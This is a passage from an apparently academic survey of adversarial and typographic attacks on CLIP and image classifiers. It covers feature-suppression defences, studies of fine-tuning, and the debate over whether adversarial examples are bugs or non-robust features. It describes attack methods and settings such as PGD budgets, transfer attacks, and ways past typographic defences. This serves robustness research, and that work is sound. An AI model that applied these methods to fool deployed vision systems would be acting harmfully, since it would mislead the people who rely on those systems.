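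Experiments on attention heads provide stronger evidence that CLIP has a separate route for written words. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the CLS token of each layer. Information about the object grew gradually across layers, while information about the written word appeared abruptly in the second half of the model. They traced this abrupt rise to a small set of heads, at most about 10% of the total, that carry the word from the patch tokens to the CLS token. They then tested the cause in both directions, much as restoring and adding do. The attack weakened when they shifted these heads' attention away from the patches and strengthened when they shifted it towards the patches.

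The success does not carry over to imperceptible noise, because it depends on properties that such noise probably lacks. CLIP processes written words through much the same heads, whatever the words mean. Liu and colleagues identified nearly the same heads using scrambled letters as using real words, with a rank correlation of 0.98 in a small CLIP model and 0.79 in a larger one. A defender can therefore suppress reading without knowing which word the attacker chose. A defender who suppressed the gibbon features to counter a faint perturbation aimed at "gibbon" would need to know the target, and would also stop CLIP from recognising real gibbons. Suppressing hundreds of incidental features could damage its recognition of many other things.

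Typographic attacks are much harder to adapt to a defence than PGD attacks. Hufe and colleagues say they could not test attacks designed against their own method because an attacker can't follow a gradient through the choice of a word. An attacker could still try different fonts and positions, and Liu and colleagues list warped, handwritten and very faint text as possible ways past their defence. An attacker using PGD can compute the gradient through the model with the suppression in place and look for a perturbation that uses other features. A fair test of feature suppression against imperceptible attacks would have to allow this.

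Constant suppression also does some harm here, although less than in the robot study. Liu and colleagues' method raised accuracy under attack by up to 46.9 points, but one version of it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 3.3 points in the largest model. Suppressing a head only when it was unusually active reduced that loss to 0.4 points and kept most of the benefit. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much suppression reduces CLIP's ability to read useful text.

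### What fine-tuning changes

Another way to look for causes is to make a model more robust and see which features change. Two papers from 2026 compare dictionary features before and after fine-tuning (further training of a trained model). Both discuss robustness, but neither includes tests with optimised attacks.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* uses "adversarial" for training on Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise, which are common corruptions not designed to mislead the model. The researchers fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier, not CLIP, on 10,000 corrupted images at a time. Accuracy on new blurred images rose from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%. Training on blur did not help with noise, or vice versa, so there is little reason to expect either to help against PGD.

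They trained sparse autoencoders on the next-to-last layer and compared the features of each image with those of its damaged copy. The cosine similarities had almost the same distribution in the original model and the blur-trained one. From this, they suggest that the improvement may not be closely tied to fundamental changes in what the model represents. But they compared features patch by patch, while the classifier reads the CLS token. Also, a change in a few features with large margin weights would hardly affect a cosine similarity over the whole dictionary. The fine-tuned models did reach the correct class in earlier layers, so their processing had changed.

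Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP under distribution shifts in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet photographs and evaluated it on sketches, artistic renditions, unusually hard photographs and a newly collected test set. They trained one dictionary on the original CLIP's image representations and applied it to every fine-tuned version.

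Their method penalises any feature that becomes active on an image where it was inactive in the original CLIP. It also penalises changes that the dictionary can't express. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning and with a plain ℓ2 penalty on changes to the representation. In the table, unexplained variance is the fraction of variation that the dictionary fails to reproduce, and feature overlap is the fraction of active features shared with the original CLIP.

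| Model | Unexplained variance | Feature overlap | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy under shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.22 | 1.00 | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.28 | 0.19 | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 0.23 | 0.67 | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| Feature penalty | 0.25 | 0.78 | 82.9% | 64.6% |

Morelli and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning erases about 80% of CLIP's concepts. This is doubtful because the unexplained variance is above 1, which means that the dictionary does worse than always guessing the average representation and no longer fits the model. The concepts may be gone, or they may have moved to directions that the old dictionary does not capture.

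The last two rows are easier to compare, because the dictionary still fits both models. The feature penalty preserved more features than the ℓ2 penalty, but accuracy was almost the same. Keeping the representation close to the original seems to matter more here than preserving particular features.

The feature penalty also changed the relative strengths of existing features. The original CLIP mistook a picture of a pirate ship for a schooner, and its schooner feature was the most active. After fine-tuning, the pirate-ship feature was stronger and the model classified the picture correctly. Morelli and colleagues did not switch the two activations back to see whether the mistake returned, so it is unclear whether the new ranking corrected the error.

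Researchers have also fine-tuned CLIP on attacked images, producing a version called TeCoA. In tests by Nie and colleagues, an attack cut the original model's ImageNet accuracy from 57.8% to 0.2%. TeCoA was less accurate than the original on clean images, at 51.2%, but still scored 47.6% under attack. The dictionary comparison of robust ResNets covers only convolutional networks, and neither of the 2026 fine-tuning papers examined a model like TeCoA. TeCoA's training may have weakened the features that an attack uses, reduced their influence on the answer or stopped faint pixel changes from affecting them. Restoring and adding features in both versions of CLIP could help distinguish these possibilities.

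## The debate over non-robust features

If restoring the gibbon features on an attacked panda image brought back the right answer, that would show that the error depends on those features, but not why a faint pattern can change them. Photographs of gibbons may contain the same pattern in a form people don't notice, or the pattern may work because of a quirk in one trained model. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued for the first explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, and researchers have disputed it ever since.

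### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They shift and scale every feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, where ρ > 0

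E stands for the average over the data. The feature is also γ-robustly useful if some correlation remains after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every image:

E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, where γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but the worst change makes the average negative, so the feature then points to the wrong class.

For example, label gibbons +1 and pandas −1. Suppose a measure of fine stripes has a correlation of 0.3 with the label, and an attacker can shift the measure by up to 0.5 in any image. The worst-case correlation is −0.2, so the feature is non-robust. If fur colour has a correlation of 0.8 and the attacker can shift it by only 0.1, its worst-case correlation is 0.7, and it is robustly useful. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) adapts the definition to more than two classes by calling a feature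 non-robust if the perturbation makes it correlate with a different class.

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that helps it classify images, so it does not teach the network to ignore the stripes. In this account, the network has learned a real pattern in the data, and its answers look like mistakes because people judge the attacked image by features that the attack does not change.

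### Training on images with the wrong labels

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures that all seem to have the wrong label. They first trained a ResNet-50 normally, then used PGD to push each training image towards a target class and labelled the result with that class. A picture that still looks like a cat might now be labelled "deer". They then trained a new network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

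They did this on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird". Each attack took 100 steps, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet. They chose the targets in two ways. Random targets are unrelated to the visible object, so the object can't help predict the label. With fixed targets, every image is attacked toward the next class in the list and given that label, so every attacked cat is labeled "deer". A network that learned from the visible objects would then mislabel nearly every clean image, for example by calling cats "deer".

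| Training images | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy on either dataset. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the perturbations contain patterns that predict the target class on ordinary images.

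The random-target result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a perturbation can also carry traces of robust features. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. With random target labels, the feature starts out uncorrelated with the label, but the attack shifts it by 0.1 toward each new label, which is enough for a network to learn from. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on ten robust features of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy on clean images was 23.5% when the attack targets were random, but only 6.8% when they were fixed. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which matches the figure for Restricted ImageNet. The robust features account for a larger share of the CIFAR-10 figure of 63.3%, and a nonlinear classifier might extract more from them.

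The fixed-target result is therefore the stronger evidence. It also addresses a problem with the definition that Goh raised in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one counts as useful and non-robust, although its fragile part predicts nothing. An attack on such a mixture would flip only the useless part. With fixed targets, the new network would then learn to associate the robust part with the wrong class, and it would fail on clean images. It did not fail, so such mixtures can't be the whole explanation.

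### How a network can learn from perturbations

A linear classifier with two classes shows why the experiment can work. Let its weight vector w be the average of y·x over the training images, which is what one step of gradient descent from zero gives, up to a constant factor. The best ℓ2 perturbation towards label t is ε t w/‖w‖, so it is a faint copy of the average difference between the classes. A new classifier trained in the same way on the relabelled images has the weight vector

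average of t · (x + ε t w/‖w‖) = average of (t · x) + ε w/‖w‖

With random targets and enough images, the first term is close to zero, so the new classifier points in the same direction as the old one. With fixed targets, t is −y, so the first term is −w, and the total points in the right direction if ε is larger than ‖w‖. An attack also needs ε to be larger than ‖w‖ to fool the classifier on an average image, so in this simple case the new classifier learns the right direction whenever the attack is strong enough to work. Kumano and colleagues proved a related result in 2024 for networks with one hidden layer, assuming the training images are at right angles to one another.

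The calculation also shows that the experiment can succeed even if the data contain no separate set of hidden patterns. The perturbation copies whatever direction the first classifier learned, so the second one succeeds only if that direction predicts the class on clean images. To that extent, the experiment supports Ilyas and colleagues. But the classifier in the calculation has a single direction, which contains all its evidence about the class. That evidence is robust against attacks smaller than ‖w‖ and non-robust against larger ones.

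Eric Wallace similarly suggested in 2019 that the second network might simply be distilling the first. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second can't be copying the first one's weights. They agreed that the second network copies features, and said that this was their hypothesis.

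### Attacks that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that fool one network without adding anything useful. The attack on a network f lowers two losses together:

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

The first term pushes f towards the target t. The second term keeps ten other networks fᵢ, trained on the same data from different starting points, on the correct label y. A pattern that all the networks classify as "deer" would raise the second term, so the attack has to find a pattern that affects f alone.

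Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment on CIFAR-10 with ordinary PGD and with these attacks.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | Clean accuracy after training on the attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

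The 2.5% is well below chance because the new network learned from the visible objects. It gave 75.9% of clean images the next class in the list, following the shift in its training labels. The visible objects also had a strong influence with ordinary PGD. After ℓ∞ training, the network gave the shifted label more often (40.4%) than the correct one (23.7%). The ℓ2 limit here was 2.5, five times that of Ilyas and colleagues, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

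Nakkiran also constructed a dataset that should have no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a ResNet18 was trained until it had memorised nearly every label, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its predictions on almost all test images. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

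Another objection is that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous, because one can write down a function that satisfies it for any dataset. For example, a function could measure fur correctly on every photograph that could occur, but give the opposite answer for images that differ very slightly from those photographs. That function would be both useful and non-robust. The definition is informative only if it is limited to certain functions, such as those that a particular kind of network tends to learn.

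Engstrom and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can also be bugs. They claim that useful non-robust features exist, so fixing every bug would not eliminate adversarial examples. They add that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between transfer and useful features, because the attacks that don't transfer are also the ones from which a new network learns nothing. In an earlier experiment of their own, they trained five architectures on attacked images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's attacks.

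### How common each kind is

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, used transfer to estimate how many ordinary attacks are bugs. They attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, then ran the original and attacked images through four copies trained from other starting points. They measured how much the copies' average output changed, as a fraction of the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the attack changed the output about as much as a change of class would, while a value near 0 means that it had almost no effect.

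When perturbations were limited to 1/255 per pixel, 64% of successful PGD attacks scored below 0.1. The share fell to 40% at 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Attacks that exploit a bug can apparently succeed with smaller perturbations, while PGD mostly finds shared patterns when larger ones are allowed. Whether adversarial examples are bugs or features therefore depends partly on the limit, ε. These limits don't carry over to CLIP because its images have 49 times as many pixels, so the same change per pixel produces a much larger total perturbation.

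The two kinds also behave differently when someone flips, crops, rotates or recolours the attacked image slightly. Ordinary PGD images, made with a limit of 16/255, kept the target label 95% of the time. Images built with Nakkiran's method kept it 4% of the time, and 86% returned to their original class. Crawford and colleagues also repeated the relabelling experiment, where fixed targets gave 33.4% with PGD and 7.8% with attacks that don't transfer. These results support both Ilyas and colleagues and Nakkiran.

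Training networks to be less sensitive to small changes in their own weights reduced the number of bugs. At 1/255, the share of attacks scoring below 0.1 fell from 64% to 28%. But an attack that exploited shared patterns still needed an average change of about 0.013 per pixel value, compared with 0.051 in an adversarially trained network. So bugs and vulnerability to shared patterns seem to be at least partly separate weaknesses.

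All of this assumes an attack transfers because it changes patterns in the data. In toy networks, attacks also transfer between models that arrange their features in the same way. Some of the attacks that Crawford and colleagues count as using data features could therefore exploit shared interference instead.

### Other training methods and other models

A pattern that is truly informative about gibbons should help a network however it learns. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this with three methods that learn from images without labels. One learns similar representations for different versions of the same picture (contrastive learning), one fills in hidden patches, and one removes added noise (a diffusion model). Following Ilyas and colleagues, they built two training sets from CIFAR-10, one preserving the features used by a robust network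 and the other those used by an ordinary network. They trained each method on each set, then trained a linear classifier on the representations it had learned. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on the original test images as a fraction of the same method's accuracy when trained on the original images.

| Learning method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 0.88 | 0.91 |
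| Contrastive | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Filling in patches | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Removing noise | 0.83 | 0.51 |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one way of learning and not truly useful. The drop is large, but it has another possible explanation. A method that fills in patches gains most from the large, visible structures in a picture, and it may ignore a faint pattern even if that pattern predicts the class perfectly. Training with labels rewards a network for using such a pattern. The result therefore shows that these methods don't pick up the patterns, but not that the patterns carry no information. CLIP learns from captions, which often name the object, so it may fall somewhere between networks trained with labels and those trained without them.

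Transfer to CLIP gives more direct evidence. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) made targeted attacks on versions of ResNet-50, with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, and tested them on other models. Attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50 led CLIP to predict the intended class only 0.4% of the time. When the ResNet-50 was trained against very small ℓ2 attacks (a limit of 0.1), the rate rose to 11.2%, and with a limit of 1 it rose to 26.7%. For the convolutional network VGG16, the corresponding rates were 40.0%, 78.8% and 62.4%.

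Much of what a targeted attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 uses therefore does not help push CLIP to the same class. Springer and colleagues explain the improvement in transfer by the features that slightly robust networks use, which overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested, while ordinary networks share much less with one another. Beyond a certain level of robustness, a network uses too few of the fragile features that the others rely on, and transfer gets worse again.

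This fits poorly with a sharp division between robust and non-robust features. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), the same researchers argue that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. A fragile gibbon pattern would then be a faint or partial version of something a robust network also uses. Dictionary features for the target class could respond to a perturbation because it contains such a pattern, even though a person sees nothing like a gibbon in it.

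### Fragile patterns in ordinary photographs

Non-robust features should also matter in images that nobody has attacked. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 clean ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network was right and the robust one wrong on 5,002 photographs, and the reverse was true for 2,140. They attribute the ordinary network's errors on those 2,140 to natural jammers, which are fragile patterns that point to the wrong class in an unaltered photograph. Removing the high frequencies corrected 31.8% of these errors, but it also lowered accuracy from 100% to 85.1% on photographs that both networks had classified correctly.

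Part of this is a selection effect. The ordinary network gets every image in the second group wrong by definition, so any change can only help. Two ordinary networks with different starting points would also disagree on some images, so a group like this would exist even without natural jammers.

In a more informative test, Zhang and colleagues moved the fine detail of a jammed photograph onto another photograph that both networks recognised. The networks gave the hybrid the jammed photograph's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases, close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing among a thousand classes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine detail misleads the network only in combination with the coarse structure of its own image. The detail may instead always push the network weakly towards the same class, but change its answer only when it was already unsure. Measuring how the hybrids'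 class scores changed would help distinguish between these explanations. If the effect does depend on the rest of the image, a list of changed dictionary features could leave out the combination that matters.

### Two meanings of "feature"

Much of the debate is hard to connect with dictionaries because the word "feature" has two meanings. For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is a function of the image, and it is useful if it predicts labels in the data. Researchers can check this without looking inside the model under attack. A dictionary feature is a direction that one autoencoder found in one model. It also gives a number for every image, so researchers can test whether that number is useful and robust. But dictionary features need not match patterns in the data one to one.

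Another experiment shows that removing patterns from the data doesn't determine what a network will learn. Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 meant to contain only the features that a robust network uses. A network trained normally on it classified 85.4% of clean images and 21.9% of attacked images correctly, while a network trained on the original images had 0% accuracy under attack. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger attack, accuracy under attack was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Most of the successful attacks also changed the output of retrained copies, so bugs were not the main cause. The network had apparently learned fragile features from images that were supposed to exclude them. Crawford and colleagues conclude that features depend on how a network processes its input as well as on the dataset.

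Stevinson and colleagues go further, arguing that the same feature can be robust in one model and brittle in another. In their account, a feature is robust if its direction is at right angles to the directions the model uses to decide between classes, and brittle if it overlaps with them. In one toy experiment, they forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs. This result follows from the formula for the best attack in a linear network, but it shows that fragility can change while the data stay the same.

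The account contradicts Ilyas and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because the two describe different things. Under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, a fixed function of the pixels is either robust or not, regardless of the model. Stevinson and colleagues describe a concept that different models can compute and store in different ways. A model that stores it with more overlap computes a different, more fragile function of the pixels.

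Interference might also explain the relabelling experiment. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* suggests that perturbations encode "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", where a circuit is a group of connected units that carries out a computation. The paper lists this in a table of possible explanations but doesn't test it. The toy network of Stevinson and colleagues suggests how it could work. The attack raises the target class's own inputs, which predict the class on clean data. A new network trained on the attacked data could learn about the target from these inputs, even if most of the push in the original attack came from overlaps.

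A pattern can help a model classify photographs of an animal even if it has nothing to do with the animal itself. If most photographs of gibbons came from one zoo's camera, a faint trace of its image compression would predict "gibbon" on new photographs from the same source. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether non-robust features are "real" aspects of the world, beyond being useful for prediction. The relabelling experiment can't settle this, because its test images come from the same collection as its training images.

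### One pattern in three forms

If photographs of gibbons do contain a faint, fragile pattern that other pictures usually lack, and an attack adds it to a picture of a panda, a dictionary could represent the pattern in any of the three ways from the start of this question.

If the pattern occurs almost only with gibbons, the autoencoder may combine it with other evidence for gibbons in one unit, so the attack would raise a target-class feature. If the pattern also occurs on several other furry animals, the autoencoder may give it its own unit, which researchers would probably label a texture feature.

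The pattern may also be spread across many dictionary features, with no single feature representing it. Suppose that each of 400 features is on average 0.002 more active on gibbons than on pandas, and varies by about 0.02 from one photograph to the next. Any one feature would distinguish the two animals correctly only 52% of the time, so it would look incidental. If the features vary independently and roughly normally, their sum differs by 0.8 between the classes and varies by only 0.4, so it would be right about 84% of the time. An attack that raises each feature by 0.002 gives an average panda the same sum as an average gibbon. The dictionary would show many tiny changes that look unrelated, although together they form a useful, non-robust feature as Ilyas and colleagues define it.

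A quirk of one model can produce the same three results. It might directly activate a gibbon feature, activate an early filter that usually responds to fur, or combine hundreds of overlaps. No dictionary result can settle the debate alone, but each makes some explanations more likely and suggests what to test next.

If an attack raised gibbon features in the middle layers, in the same combination as on real gibbons, this would support the position of Ilyas and colleagues more than the others. Bugs and interference would remain possible, and researchers could test for a bug by checking whether the attack transfers to a retrained model. A feature may predict gibbons very well at an activation of 5.0 and not at all at 0.1. To test whether the gibbon feature's weak activation on the attacked panda is predictive, they could collect clean photographs on which the feature is equally weak and check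 whether gibbons are unusually common among them.

Many small changes in incidental features would favour superposition, but a spread-out data pattern like the one above would produce the same result, and a bug might too. The test is to add up the incidental features, each weighted by its change under attack times its margin weight, and check whether the total separates gibbons from pandas in new, clean photographs. The total must exclude the source and target features, because they would make it predictive even if the incidental features were not. If the total predicts the class, the attack is using a useful pattern, even if describing that pattern takes many dictionary features. If it doesn't, checking whether the attack transfers to other models can help distinguish overlaps that models share from accidents of a single model.

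If an attack that makes a model label an image "gibbon" activated texture features, that would fit the idea that attacks exploit real but fragile surface detail. Attacks on CLIP depend on fine detail, which is compatible with this idea. But the detail might have nothing to do with gibbons, since an early filter could respond to a grain that no photograph of a gibbon contains. Researchers would need to check whether the same texture features, at similar strengths, predict gibbons in clean photographs. They could also try the attack on a model with different early filters, such as a version of CLIP with another patch size. If the attack failed there but still fooled a retrained copy of the original design, the cause would probably be how that design processes pixels.

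Transfer and the relabelling experiment are most informative together. The table shows what each combination would suggest about a set of attacks.

| Fools a separately trained model | Teaches a new network about clean images | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A predictive pattern in the data, or interference that includes some useful features |
| Yes | No | Overlaps or weaknesses that the models share |
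| No | Yes | A predictive pattern that the second model doesn't use |
| No | No | An accident of the attacked model |

Ordinary PGD has mostly given the first combination, which is the one that can't separate Ilyas and colleagues' account from superposition. To separate them, researchers could use a dictionary to optimise a perturbation that changes the incidental features as the attack does but keeps the source and target features at their clean values. They could then train a new network on images with only that perturbation and the target label. If the network learned to recognise clean gibbons, the incidental changes would contain a predictive pattern. If it learned nothing, but a network trained with the full perturbation still learned to recognise them, the useful information would probably be in the source and target features, and the incidental changes would more likely be interference.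 The relabelling experiments described here all attacked convolutional networks, so the first step would be to repeat the basic version with attacks on CLIP.
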